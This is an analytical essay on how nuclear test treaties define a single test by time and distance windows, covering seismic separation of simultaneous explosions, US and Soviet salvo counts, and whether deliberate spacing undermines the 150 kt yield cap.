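The requirement to identify and measure each explosion began as a Soviet offer. By March 1975, according to the State Department's *Telegram 77350 From the Department of State to the Mission*, Soviet negotiators had proposed allowing larger groups of contained explosions if the layout allowed each explosion to be identified and measured. In June, the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 297* authorised the American delegation to accept such groups up to 500 kt.

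The proposed ceiling soon rose. Later that year, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Instructions for the TTBT/PNE Delegation* that the United States wanted a ceiling of one megaton (1,000 kt) and the Soviet Union wanted two. They warned that above one megaton, the ground shock from the whole group might hide an oversized explosion. The treaty's ceiling of 1,500 kt is exactly halfway between the two proposals, so it looks more like a negotiated compromise than a calculated limit.

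None of these documents explains the choice of five seconds or 40 km. Research from the same decade on double explosions shows roughly what distant seismometers could tell apart.

### How two signals merge

An explosion's fastest seismic waves are P waves, which alternately compress and stretch the rock. The Earth absorbs their high frequencies along the way, so a distant seismometer records mostly slow vibrations, at around one cycle per second (1 hertz, or Hz). The shaking also lasts far longer than the explosion. If a second device goes off soon after the first, its waves arrive while the ground is still moving, and the seismometer records the sum of both sets of waves.

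If both explosions produce the same waveform *y*(*t*), and the second arrives *T* seconds later with *a* times the amplitude, the combined signal is

*z*(*t*) = *y*(*t*) + *a y*(*t* − *T*).

At a frequency *f*, the amplitude of the combined signal is that of the first signal multiplied by

√(1 + *a*² + 2*a* cos 2π*fT*).

The waves reinforce each other at some frequencies and partly cancel at others. For a delay of *T* seconds, the weak points in the spectrum, called nulls, are 1/*T* Hz apart, so an analyst who can find several nulls can work out the delay. With a five-second delay, the nulls are only 0.2 Hz apart, and many fall within the range that distant stations record. If the delay is 0.1 second, the first null is at 5 Hz, where a distant station usually receives very little signal.

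This calculation assumes that the two signals simply add. They may not if the first explosion has damaged the rock around the second.

### Why two legal explosions can look like one illegal one

Seismologists estimate yield from body-wave magnitude, written *m*b, a logarithmic measure of the P wave's amplitude. An increase of one unit means ten times the amplitude. For the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, in *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*, use the relation

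*m*b = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*,

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. A 100 kt explosion gives a magnitude of 5.95, a 150 kt explosion about 6.08 and a 200 kt explosion about 6.18. If two 100 kt devices go off together and their signals merge, an observer may therefore see what appears to be one explosion well above the limit.

The pair may look larger than 200 kt. Two identical signals that arrive together have twice the amplitude of one, which raises the magnitude by 0.30, to 6.25. By the Semipalatinsk relation, a single explosion would need about 250 kt to reach that magnitude. Distant seismometers therefore measure a group's total yield only approximately, even when the signals coincide exactly.

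Yield estimates for single explosions were also rough. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) reports that people commonly quoted an uncertainty factor of two for Soviet tests, so an estimate for a 150 kt test could plausibly fall between 75 and 300 kt. It argues that combining several types of seismic wave could reduce the factor to about 1.5, and calibrating the test site with explosions of known yield could reduce it to 1.3.

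An explosion's seismic magnitude depends on geology as well as yield. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens P waves, so explosions there register 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units lower than comparable ones at the Soviet sites. Doubling the yield adds only 0.23 units. Peaceful explosions could take place in many geological settings, where nobody had calibrated the relation between magnitude and yield. According to the State Department, this is why the United States wanted in early 1975 to limit single contained peaceful explosions to 100 kt.

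### Experiments with double explosions

A real double explosion provided a favourable test. Soviet engineers had set off two large chemical charges near Alma Ata, now Almaty in Kazakhstan, to build a dam. The charges were equivalent to 1.7 and 3.6 kt, and went off 3.56 seconds apart. Flinn, Cohen and McCowan (1972), in *Detection and Analysis of Multiple Seismic Events*, studied the signals from seven seismometers at Mould Bay in northern Canada, 6,712 km away. (Their text dates the blast to 1965, but their table gives 21 October 1966.)

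Seven methods of measuring the delay, from reading the traces by eye to analysing the pattern of nulls, all gave 3.6 or 3.7 seconds, with estimated errors of between 0.1 and 0.5 second. Even the untreated traces clearly showed two arrivals. The signals also gave a fair idea of the charges' relative size, since the second arrival had 1.7 times the amplitude of the first, compared with 1.6 times in measurements near the site.

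A single explosion can produce two arrivals, because some of its energy travels up to the surface, bounces back down and reaches the seismometer slightly later. Flinn and colleagues could often recognise this echo because the reflection usually inverts the wave, which moves the nulls to different frequencies. They found a possible weak arrival about 3.75 seconds after the start of a comparison event, and concluded from its inverted shape that the event was probably not a double explosion.

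Explosions separated by shorter delays were much harder to tell apart. Lambert, Bache and Savino (1977), in *Simulation and Decomposition of Multiple Explosions*, built artificial salvos by adding together recordings of three Nevada tests, MAST, COLBY and POOL. They passed the combined signals through filters that each kept only a narrow range of frequencies, and looked for separate peaks.

The simplest case imitated three equal explosions, set 355 metres apart in a row and fired together. At stations in line with the row, the signals arrived 0.093 second apart because the waves travelled different distances. The three peaks began to separate at about 40 Hz. For delays from 0.034 to 2 seconds, the peaks began to separate at a frequency, in hertz, of about 3.5 divided by the delay in seconds.

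The method could recover delays of about 0.1 second only very close to the explosions, because noise masked the necessary high frequencies beyond about 1.5 km. For teleseismic signals, Lambert and colleagues put the usable range at about 0.3 to 3.5 Hz. The table applies their rule to several delays.

| Delay between arrivals | Frequency needed | Position in the teleseismic range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 second | 35 Hz | Ten times too high |
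| 1 second | 3.5 Hz | At the upper edge |
| 2 seconds | 1.75 Hz | Inside |
| 5 seconds | 0.7 Hz | Well inside |

The rule proved slightly optimistic when they tried it on a distant recording of MAST. To simulate three explosions, they added together three copies of the signal, two of them delayed. With delays of 0.2 and 0.4 second, or 0.5 and 1 second, they could not confidently separate the explosions. With delays of one and two seconds, they could see the first and last explosions, but only in the lowest of 15 filters, at 3 Hz. The middle explosion did not show up at all, although it was as large as the others.

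A more sophisticated method can find shorter delays if the analyst knows a lot about the source. *On detecting and estimating multiple arrivals from underground nuclear explosions* describes a search for echoes in the signals of nine nuclear explosions. For the PILEDRIVER test, the search found a delay of 0.15 second, the shortest estimate in the literature at the time. But the search relied on the assumptions that the explosion's signal had a standard form and that there was a single reflection. An observer of an undeclared salvo would not know how many explosions to look for.

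### Seventeen near-simultaneous pairs at Semipalatinsk

Western seismologists often missed one explosion of a pair when the Soviet Union set off two close together. Khalturin and colleagues compared the official Russian list of tests with Western detections and found 17 pairs at Semipalatinsk that went off almost simultaneously or within about ten seconds. According to their text, Western seismologists detected both explosions in five cases, one in eleven and neither in one. Their table gives these counts as four, twelve and one.

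The four pairs in the table were 4.8, 4.9, 8.8 and 10.0 seconds apart. In each pair, one explosion was in the Degelen area of the test site and the other in the Balapan area, which helped observers tell them apart by location as well as time. In January 1974, Western agencies also detected two explosions 4.4 seconds apart, which the official list counts as one test.

The table gives no intervals for the pairs with missed explosions, so we can't use them to find the shortest gap that seismologists could resolve. Some of the missed explosions may also have been too small to detect even alone. Thirteen of the 14 had official yields below 20 kt, and Western networks also missed 47 other tests at the site, many of them tiny.

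The exception came on 29 March 1977, when Western seismologists detected a test at Degelen with a magnitude of 5.4 but missed one in the Murzhik area, officially listed at between 20 and 150 kt. By the Semipalatinsk relation between yield and magnitude, even 20 kt should produce a magnitude of about 5.4, so the missed test should have been at least as easy to detect as the other. The two signals probably merged, in which case observers would have attributed the energy of both explosions to one.

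### How well the evidence explains the numbers

Five seconds is longer than the shortest delay that distant seismometers could resolve. Flinn and colleagues had measured a gap of 3.56 seconds four years before the two countries signed the PNE Treaty. But they had a clean record of just two charges of similar size, whereas the treaty had to cover groups of many explosions, some possibly undeclared.

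Measuring each yield is also harder than counting explosions. When Lambert and colleagues simulated widely spaced explosions, the relative amplitudes they recovered were typically wrong by up to a factor of two, and sometimes by much more. On the Semipalatinsk relation, doubling the amplitude multiplies the estimated yield by about 2.5, so that error could make a 100 kt device look like a 250 kt one. The simulations used recordings from within about 20 km of the explosions, where conditions were far better than at a distant station.

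The distance limit matters because the distance between two explosions also affects the delay between their waves at a station. Flinn and colleagues calculated that the 150 metres between the charges near Alma Ata could change the delay in Canada by at most about 0.01 second. At the same rate, a separation of 40 km could change it by up to about 2.7 seconds. Waves from two explosions five seconds and 40 km apart could therefore arrive 2.3 to 7.7 seconds apart, depending on the direction of the station. A country could time two explosions so that their waves reached one station together, but the waves would arrive separately at stations in other directions.

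Dividing 40 km by five seconds gives 8 km per second, which is close to the speed of P waves just below the Earth's crust. No known document gives this as the reason for the two limits, and the match may be a coincidence. The same calculation for the weapon-test rule gives 20 km per second, which is faster than any seismic wave.

The reason for the 0.1 second in the weapon-test rule can also only be inferred. Distant seismometers cannot separate explosions 0.1 second apart, but they generally cannot separate explosions one second apart either. If the negotiators had wanted to count as one test all explosions that look like one from abroad, they would have needed a longer window. The protocol's separate two-second rule for tests above 35 kt fits the seismic limit better, since the method of Lambert and colleagues stopped working at about two seconds.

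The shorter window may have been chosen to cover explosions whose signals reinforce each other. Within a two-kilometre circle, differences in distance can add about 0.13 second to the delay, so two explosions that fit both windows arrive at most about 0.23 second apart. If the signal were a pure 1 Hz wave, two equal explosions would produce between 1.5 and 2 times the amplitude of one. On the Semipalatinsk relation, two 100 kt devices would look like a single explosion of roughly 170 to 250 kt and appear to break the limit. If the waves arrived half a second apart, they would largely cancel, and the pair could look smaller than either device alone.

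## How the definition changes the count of past tests

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, 47% more than the Soviet Union's 715. It fired 1,149 devices, only 19% more than the Soviet Union's 969, because the Soviet Union much more often fired several devices in a single test. The American totals come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015). The Soviet totals come from an official Russian list of 1996, as reported in the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*.

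### Salvos in the two programmes

The table sorts the tests of both countries by the number of devices in each.

| Devices in the test | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 991 | 570 |
| 2 | 42 | 85 |
| 3 | 14 | 33 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 |
| **All tests** | **1,054** | **715** |
| **All devices** | **1,149** | **969** |

Two of the Soviet figures in the Natural Resources Defense Council's paper need correcting. The scanned text lists three tests with three devices, but there must be 33 such tests for the totals to add up. The paper also reports that the 145 Soviet salvos "involved 254 detonations", but they involved 399. The figure of 254 is the surplus of devices over tests (969 minus 715). For the United States, the paper gives 158 detonations, which is the total number of devices in the 63 American salvos. The American figure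 comparable to 254 is the surplus of 95.

The *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program* gives 967 Soviet devices and 144 salvos. It draws on a later edition of the same Russian list, so the small difference is probably a compilation error.

Salvos made up 20% of Soviet tests and 6% of American ones. Each country's total includes more than 200 tests in the air, in water or in space. Among underground tests alone, the shares were about 29% and 8%.

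Soviet practice also varied between sites. At Semipalatinsk, about a third of the underground tests were salvos, usually of two or three devices. At Novaya Zemlya, 28 of the 39 underground tests were salvos, averaging 4.4 devices each. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) describes a site far above the Arctic Circle with blizzards on 50 to 60 days a year. Preparing a test there must have been expensive, which probably encouraged testers to fire several devices at once.

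The last Soviet test, at Novaya Zemlya on 24 October 1990, used eight devices, equalling the Soviet record set at the same site in August 1975. It was the only Soviet test of 1990, while the United States carried out eight that year. The Soviet test used as many devices as eight single-device tests, but comparing only the numbers of tests would suggest that the Soviet programme had almost stopped.

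The two countries' lists also differ in how they treat very small explosions. The U.S. Department of Energy lists every detonation regardless of yield, including a 1957 safety experiment that released the energy of one gram of TNT. The Russian list leaves out experiments with yields of up to about one ton, unless the device failed or the purpose was safety. Some very small Soviet experiments may therefore be missing from the total of 715.

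### Huron Landing and Diamond Ace

On 23 September 1982, the United States fired two devices, Huron Landing and Diamond Ace, in the same Nevada tunnel. The U.S. Department of Energy gives the same firing time for both, to the hundredth of a second, and coordinates about 12 metres apart. The government announced them as two tests, and they still have separate numbers in the list, 912 and 913. The 1990 definition would count them as one test, because it groups explosions that occur within 0.1 second and a two-kilometre circle.

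Other pairs received a single number from the start. On 27 September 1978, the United States fired two devices in one shaft, one about 210 metres below the other. The list counts them as one test, number 842, with two detonations. The difference may come from who ran the experiments. The Livermore laboratory supplied both devices in 1978, whereas Livermore sponsored Diamond Ace and Los Alamos sponsored Huron Landing, each with the Defense Department.

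Merging Huron Landing and Diamond Ace would reduce the American total to 1,053 tests and leave the number of detonations at 1,149. The merged test would still be under the 150 kt limit, because each device yielded less than 20 kt.

The U.S. Department of Energy acknowledges the problem but has chosen not to recategorise past tests to fit the 1990 definition. It gives Huron Landing and Diamond Ace as an example of the consequences, so there may be other cases. It also prints the treaty definition directly above its table of tests and detonations, so a reader could easily assume that the total of 1,054 follows from that definition.

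The policy is sensible, though the department does not explain it. Test names and numbers appear in decades of other records, so renumbering the list would make those records harder to use. No legal duty depends on the old categories either, since the definition took effect only in December 1990.

The department would also struggle to apply the definition consistently. It lists firing times to the hundredth of a second where it has them, and otherwise enters a default of 0.00 seconds. Engineers usually aimed for an exact hour, minute or second, but the firing system could add a delay of up to 0.15 second, which is longer than the treaty's 0.1-second window. If two nearby devices both have the default entry, nobody can tell from the list whether they went off within that window.

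Some explosions were far enough apart to count as separate tests regardless of their timing. Wexford and Dolcetto, both on 30 August 1984, have listed times of 14:45:00.00 and 14:45:00.10. The first time may be only a default, so the real gap is uncertain, but their coordinates put them about 13 km apart.

### The Soviet test of 30 January 1974

The Russian authorities, by contrast, published their official list after the 1990 protocol and applied the protocol's definition to earlier tests too. Kim, Richards and colleagues found that the Russian records for Semipalatinsk follow the definition with one exception (*Borovoye Digital Seismogram Archive for Underground Nuclear Tests During 1966–1996*, 2001).

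The exception is test number 396, a Soviet test in a tunnel in the Degelen area on 30 January 1974. Western agencies detected two explosions 4.4 seconds apart, with magnitudes of 4.9 and 5.4. The usual relation between magnitude and yield for Semipalatinsk gives roughly 4 and 18 kt. The gap is 44 times the definition's limit, so the list should show two tests, which would bring the Soviet total to 716. If the same explosions had taken place at an engineering project, the PNE Treaty's five-second rule would have made them one group.

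This may not be the only exception. Seismologists noticed it because both signals were strong enough and far enough apart to detect. The Russian list contains no firing times or coordinates, so outsiders cannot check most of its salvos against the definition.

The same problem affects pairs that Russia lists as separate tests. Of the 17 pairs at Semipalatinsk that went off within about ten seconds of each other, ten had both explosions in the same area of the site. The *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program* gives no interval for any of those ten, so the published data do not show whether each pair meets the definition of two tests.

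For peaceful explosions away from the test sites, the Russian list uses the five-second and 40 km limits instead, so the total of 715 combines tests counted under two different definitions. This probably has little effect on the total, because few peaceful explosions were salvos. According to the official Russian figures in the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the 156 tests with a peaceful purpose used 173 devices, while the 559 military tests used 796.

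Timing could still make a large difference in individual cases. On 24 September 1983, Soviet engineers near Astrakhan fired six devices of 8.5 kt each, at intervals of five minutes, to create underground cavities. They appear in the list as six separate explosions. If the engineers had fired them five seconds apart, and the shafts were close enough together, they would have counted as a single group of 51 kt and the Soviet total would be five lower.

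### India and Pakistan in 1998

India reported firing three devices on 11 May 1998 and two on 13 May. Pakistan reported firing five on 28 May and one on 30 May. The Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Weapons Tests, 1945-1998* (1998) counts each day's explosions as one test, so India's five devices make two tests and Pakistan's six also make two. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* does the same. Including India's 1974 test, this method gives India three tests and Pakistan two.

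India and Pakistan are not parties to the TTBT, but both organisations use its definition so that their figures for the two countries are comparable with those for the United States and the Soviet Union. Counting devices instead would give six for each country, which would make the two programmes look equal in size.

The comparison also depends on the two governments' own reports. Both organisations describe each day's explosions as simultaneous, but they do not give the fractions of a second between explosions or the distances between shafts. They therefore apply the definition loosely, counting each simultaneous salvo as one test.

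### Limits on number and limits on yield

A government may want its salvo to count as one test or as several, depending on what the treaty limits. If a treaty limits only the number of tests, a country that wants to fire eight 50 kt devices does best to fire them all together, as one 400 kt test. If the treaty instead limits only the yield of each test, to 150 kt, the country has to split the devices into at least three tests and loses nothing by splitting them into eight.

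A longer time window makes a limit on yield stricter and a limit on the number of tests looser, because it can combine several explosions into one test with a higher yield. With a window of 0.1 second, the explosions of January 1974 count as two tests of about 4 and 18 kt. With a window of five seconds, they count as one test of about 22 kt. A negotiator who wants to restrain both yield and the number of tests cannot do so just by changing the length of the window.

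The TTBT caps each test at 150 kt and also requires each party to keep its number of tests to a minimum. A country that took both duties seriously but still wanted to fire a given set of devices would group them into as few tests as the cap allowed. The number of tests would be at least the total yield divided by 150 kt, rounded up, and sometimes more. For example, four devices of 80 kt total 320 kt, which gives a minimum of three tests, but any two together would exceed the cap, so the country needs four.

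The duty to minimise the number is too vague to have much force. The yield limit is precise, but it discourages only salvos whose total would exceed it. Salvos became more common at Semipalatinsk after both countries had pledged to respect the 150 kt limit. They made up 24 of the 150 tests there (16%) from 1966 to 1976, and 86 of 169 (51%) from 1977 to 1989.

Salvos became more common under a yield limit partly because most tests were far below it. The annual yields in the *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program* imply an average of about 45 kt per test at Semipalatinsk from 1977 to 1989, counting the combined yield of each salvo. The pattern was similar at Novaya Zemlya. Seismic data from IRIS (2001), a consortium of seismological institutions, include five tests there between October 1984 and October 1990, each with three to eight devices and a magnitude between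 5.58 and 5.89. If the relation between magnitude and yield at Semipalatinsk roughly holds for Novaya Zemlya, each test's total yield was between about 30 and 85 kt, and the final test, with eight devices, yielded about 45 kt, or less than 6 kt per device.

The largest salvo, at Novaya Zemlya on 12 September 1973, released about 4,200 kt, 28 times the limit later set for a single test. That limit ruled out salvos of that size but still allowed groups of small devices.

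The figures show that a country can test more devices without carrying out more tests. The rise in salvos is not evidence that the duty to minimise the number of tests was working, because the treaty was not yet in force and did not yet define a test, and firing devices together saved money anyway.

A limit on the number of devices would remove the incentive to bundle them, but it would be hard to verify under the 1990 protocol because inspectors can count only the canisters, not the devices inside them.

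## What the windows prevent and what deliberate spacing leaves open

The windows determine in advance whether a salvo counts as one test. They also keep a country from passing off one oversized explosion as several smaller ones fired together. But a country chooses when to fire, so it can often space its explosions to fall just outside a window.

### Explanations that no longer work

The two governments disagreed about yields even without having to argue about what to count as one test. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150 kt limit. A year later the Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of the more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 could have best estimates above the limit, depending on the method. The same methods gave estimates above the limit for a similar number of American tests, and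 measurement error could explain both sets of estimates.

At the time, the TTBT did not define a test. If the Soviet Union had claimed that a suspicious signal came from two legal 100 kt devices, the treaty's text would not have ruled the claim out.

Since 1990, a country making the same claim would be admitting a violation. If seismometers recorded what looked like a 200 kt explosion, and the country replied that it had fired two 100 kt devices together in neighbouring shafts, it would be admitting to a 200 kt test. It could instead say that the devices were more than two kilometres apart, or that one fired half a second after the other. For tests of this size, though, the two-second rule requires both countries to have agreed on verification beforehand. If the country claimed a gap of several seconds, the seismic record should normally show two arrivals.

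This protection is weaker for small devices, because the two-second rule covers only tests above 35 kt. If a country fired five 34 kt devices at half-second intervals, for a combined yield of 170 kt, they would count as five tests and would not require anyone's agreement. Distant observers might be unable to tell how many explosions there were, so the old argument could start again.

### Spacing weapon tests

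Two 100 kt devices in shafts 1 km apart count as one forbidden test if they explode 0.05 second apart, as two tests that need agreed verification if 0.5 second apart, and as two ordinary tests if three seconds apart.

Waiting three seconds between the explosions adds almost no work or expense, because the country still evacuates the area once and uses the same crews and instruments for both devices. The main difficulty is that the shock from the first explosion reaches the other shaft after roughly a quarter of a second, so the second device and its cables have to survive the shaking until the device fires.

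The country doesn't gain much by waiting three seconds to make the pair legal, either. Neither device may exceed 150 kt, and because each exceeds 50 kt, the other side is still allowed to measure both.

A tester gains more from spacing when the devices are smaller. Two 30 kt devices fired together in neighbouring shafts count as one 60 kt test, which is open to measurement. If they are fired 0.2 second apart, they count as two tests, each below the usual triggers for measurement and too small for the two-second rule.

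The protocol limits this advantage by also letting the other side measure one of the largest tests in any year when no test exceeds 50 kt. Suppose a country fires ten pairs of 30 kt devices in one year. The other side may measure all 20 explosions if the country fires each pair together, but only one if it fires the devices in each pair 0.2 second apart.

Under the 1990 protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a country can't remove the other side's right to measure a test by postponing it to the next calendar year. If the other side has chosen to measure a test of 50 kt or less, the right to measure that test carries over and is added to its rights for the new year.

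A country also cannot easily declare two small tests and then merge them at the last minute. Merging two 30 kt tests would raise the planned yield to 60 kt. When a planned yield rises above 50 kt, the other side may reconsider an earlier decision not to measure. If it decides to measure, the testing country must ordinarily wait at least 180 days from that decision before testing.

These safeguards still leave a gap in verification. The country in the example has not broken the 150 kt limit, since even the joined pairs yield only 60 kt. But by delaying half of its 20 explosions by a fifth of a second, it has kept 19 of them away from foreign instruments.

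### Spacing peaceful explosions

Suppose a country wants to fire eleven 150 kt devices within a few kilometres of each other for an engineering project. Their total yield is 1,650 kt, 150 kt over the limit for one group. The table shows how pauses longer than the PNE Treaty's five-second window change the result.

| Timing | How the explosions count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No gap longer than five seconds | One group of 1,650 kt | Forbidden |
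| Six-second pause after the fifth explosion, shorter gaps elsewhere | Groups of 750 and 900 kt | Allowed if the two countries agree on procedures to identify and measure each explosion |
| Six-second pause after every explosion | Eleven single explosions of 150 kt | Allowed without special agreement; the other side may measure each yield |

A single pause anywhere in the sequence would be enough, because ten 150 kt devices add up to exactly 1,500 kt. The pause makes the total legal, but both groups exceed 150 kt, so the conditions on large groups still apply. The other side can therefore block both groups by refusing to agree on procedures.

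If the country pauses after every explosion, it no longer needs that agreement, and the whole sequence lasts a minute. The other side keeps its right to measure each declared explosion but loses the local seismic network, which is reserved for groups above 150 kt. A hidden extra explosion is therefore a greater concern. The longer gaps partly make up for this, because distant seismometers can separate explosions six seconds apart much more easily than simultaneous ones.

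The 1,500 kt ceiling would have done little to limit a programme as ambitious as the Soviet canal project. If the project's largest planned salvo, of 3,000 kt, had consisted of twenty 150 kt devices, a six-second pause after the tenth would have split it into two groups of 1,500 kt each.

Canal builders could not have put a pause after every device, because a row of charges makes a clean trench only if they go off together. One pause in the middle might have spoiled only the join between two stretches of canal. Engineering would therefore have limited deliberate spacing more than the treaty did.

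### Whether spacing defeats the purpose of the cap

Since a pause of a few seconds can make a forbidden salvo legal, the windows may look like a serious loophole. The case against that view runs as follows:

1. The purpose of the cap is to limit what a country can learn by exploding one large device.
2. Separate devices do not combine into a larger device, however close together they explode.
3. Spacing lets a country fire more devices, but it does not let the country fire a device above the cap.
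4. Spacing therefore gains a country little of what the cap is supposed to deny it.

Good evidence supports the first premise. The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* describes the limit as militarily important because it rules out tests of weapons "beyond the fractional-megaton range", meaning about a million tons of TNT or more. The Arms Control Association describes the effect in nearly the same way.

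The PNE Treaty supports the same conclusion. Its negotiators refused to raise the yield limit for a single explosion but let the total yield of a group reach ten times that limit, which suggests that the total was not their main concern.

The second premise follows from how fast a nuclear explosion happens. A modern strategic warhead has two stages. A fission explosion in the first stage, the primary, compresses and heats the fuel in the second until it ignites. Stages can combine this way only inside one device. Von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) explain in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* that a fission explosion takes much less than a millionth of a second. Light travels only 300 metres in a millionth of a second. If two devices in shafts 1 km apart fire at the same instant, each has finished exploding before anything from the other can reach it.

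Von Hippel and colleagues also point out that some stages of a nuclear explosion require a minimum temperature, which is hard to reach below a certain yield. Many small explosions in separate shafts don't reach the temperature of one larger explosion. A designer therefore can't learn whether a 300 kt warhead works by firing two 150 kt devices, either 0.05 second or three seconds apart.

The argument is weaker than it looks because knowledge accumulates between explosions, even though yield does not. A designer can test the primary of a large weapon at low yield, study the results and improve the design for the next test. The Natural Resources Defense Council notes that 453 of the 715 Soviet tests yielded less than 20 kt, and takes this as a sign that many, if not most, were tests of primaries. So a country can learn a good deal about a large weapon without exceeding the cap, although it can't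 test the complete weapon at full yield.

Spacing explosions seconds apart doesn't let a laboratory learn from one before the next, because analysing the data and changing the design takes weeks or months. A window that counted all tests spaced far enough apart for such learning as one test would have to last for months or years, and it would amount to a limit on the whole testing programme.

### Purposes for which the total matters

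The conclusion depends on the first premise, but a limit on nuclear explosions could have purposes other than the cap. For some purposes, the total yield or the number of devices matters instead.

Excavation is the clearest case. How much rock a country moves depends on all the charges it fires, and the Soviet canal would have needed several hundred. The negotiators were not trying to prevent projects on that scale. The PNE Treaty limits each group but allows any number of groups, on any number of days, so the Soviet Union could have dug the canal one group at a time.

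Fallout also adds up from one explosion to the next. It was a major reason for the public opposition to testing that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*. In the autumn of 1961 the Soviet Union carried out 30 atmospheric tests within 60 days, with a greater total yield than all previous tests. The pauses between those 30 tests did not reduce the fallout.

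A yield cap of 150 kt per test would not have solved this problem. The Natural Resources Defense Council estimated that all Soviet tests after 1963 released about 38,000 kt in total. A country could release the same amount under the cap with 254 tests.

Yield is also a poor guide to how much radioactivity escapes. Nordyke compares two Soviet cratering explosions of 1965. About 20% of the radioactive products escaped from the 140 kt Chagan explosion, but only 3.5% from the 1.1 kt Sary-Uzen explosion, which was buried deeper for its yield. The Limited Test Ban Treaty needs no rule for grouping explosions, because its ban on spreading debris across borders applies whatever their yield or timing.

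A third possible purpose is to limit how many weapon designs a country tries. The preamble of the TTBT gives this reading some support, because its goals include ending the nuclear arms race and eventually all weapon tests. By that measure the cap achieved little. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that the test treaties had not reduced the amount of testing or stopped the development of new warhead types.

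A country with eight designs, each below 18 kt, can legally test all eight in one salvo or in eight separate tests, so spacing does not let it try any more of them. To restrain that country, a treaty would have to limit the number of devices, lower the yield limit, or combine a low limit with a quota.

A Senate amendment proposed in 1987 would have set a low yield threshold and allowed a small quota of tests up to 15 kt. Like any limit on the number of tests, this quota would have given a country a reason to fire devices together instead of spacing them, as long as their combined yield stayed within 15 kt.

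### Astrakhan, 24 September 1983

The six 8.5 kt explosions near Astrakhan in 1983 show that engineers can have good reasons unrelated to a treaty for spacing explosions. The explosions took place five minutes apart over 25 minutes, and each interval was 60 times the PNE Treaty's window.

The purpose was to create cavities in a thick layer of salt, where the gas industry could store gas condensate, a liquid that comes up with natural gas. Nordyke says several small explosions were chosen because larger ones risked earthquake-like damage. Astrakhan, a city of more than half a million people, was about 40 km away, and there were smaller towns and industrial plants nearby. That risk limited the size of each explosion, and the amount of storage the gas field needed determined the number. Firing them a few minutes apart also meant fewer evacuations and less disruption than firing them on separate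 days.

The storage volume added up across the explosions. Thirteen explosions at the site between 1980 and 1983, with a total yield of about 115 kt, created roughly 400,000 cubic metres of storage, or about 3,500 cubic metres per kiloton. A single 15 kt explosion near Orenburg had created a cavity of 50,000 cubic metres, about 3,300 per kiloton. So it made little difference to the volume whether the energy came from one device or several, or how long the engineers waited between them. (Compute carries forward in a similar way when a developer saves a model's weights and trains them further.)

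The engineers set off six 8.5 kt explosions five minutes apart and got the storage volume of one 51 kt explosion. The shaking did not add up, because the ground had time to settle between explosions. If the relation between yield and magnitude at Semipalatinsk is a fair guide, a single 51 kt explosion would have produced seismic waves about 3.8 times as large as those from an 8.5 kt explosion.

They had used similar intervals before, firing two devices four minutes apart at the same site in 1981 and four devices at five-minute intervals in 1982. When a job called for simultaneous explosions, they fired devices together. In 1984, for example, they set off two 1.8 kt devices at once, 75 metres apart, to break up ore in a phosphate mine on the Kola Peninsula.

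The treaty gave them no obvious reason to wait. Even if the six explosions near Astrakhan had counted as one group of 51 kt, they would not have brought observers under the original protocol. The right to measure a group of that size came only with the 1990 protocol.

The engineers had other reasons for the timing, but an observer who knew only the firing times could not have distinguished this sequence from a deliberate attempt to stay outside the window.

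### Fixed lines and purpose-based standards

Legal scholars distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what counts as a breach, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves someone to judge each case afterwards. Rules are more predictable and easier to apply, but they prohibit some harmless conduct, permit some harmful conduct and let people arrange their conduct to avoid them. Standards can follow the purpose of a law more closely, but they need a judge whom both sides accept.

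The windows are rules, but each treaty also contains standards. The TTBT requires the parties to keep the number of tests "to a minimum". The PNE Treaty, formally the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), forbids any explosion that does not "carry out a peaceful application". The agreed statement makes this second standard more precise by ruling out development tests. According to the U.S. Department of State, the statement also rules out using test facilities, instruments or procedures alongside a peaceful explosion.

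The two countries could also have defined a test by a standard, such as counting explosions as one test if they serve the same experiment or project. If a country put 0.2 second between two devices just to avoid measurement, the explosions would then count as one test, because the delay would not change the purpose of the experiment.

Counting by project would work badly in other cases, however. The Soviet canal was one project, so several hundred explosions over several years would have counted as one unit and exceeded any plausible limit on the total. Huron Landing and Diamond Ace, the simultaneous American pair of 1982, might have counted as two tests because they had different sponsors, although distant seismometers could not have separated them. The windows depend on times and places, which instruments can check. A project's purpose is often known only to the country that runs it, and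 weapon laboratories have strong reasons to keep it secret.

A duty based on a treaty's purpose settles little by itself. Before ratification, as the Office of Technology Assessment explains, international law obliged both countries not to defeat the "objective and purpose" of treaties they had signed and still intended to ratify. This duty plainly ruled out testing a 300 kt device, but it gave no clear answer about testing two 100 kt devices half a second apart.

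There was also no court to rule on a country's purpose. The PNE Treaty sets up a Joint Consultative Commission, where the two countries can discuss compliance and "situations which may be considered ambiguous". The TTBT requires them to consult and answer inquiries as necessary. Under these arrangements, a country can ask why the other keeps firing 30 kt devices in pairs 0.2 second apart, but it can't impose its own answer.

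The fixed windows are the better choice for the yield cap itself. A country that spaces its explosions just outside them gets another legal explosion, but not a larger device. Two governments that distrust each other would lose more from arguing about motives than from this kind of spacing.

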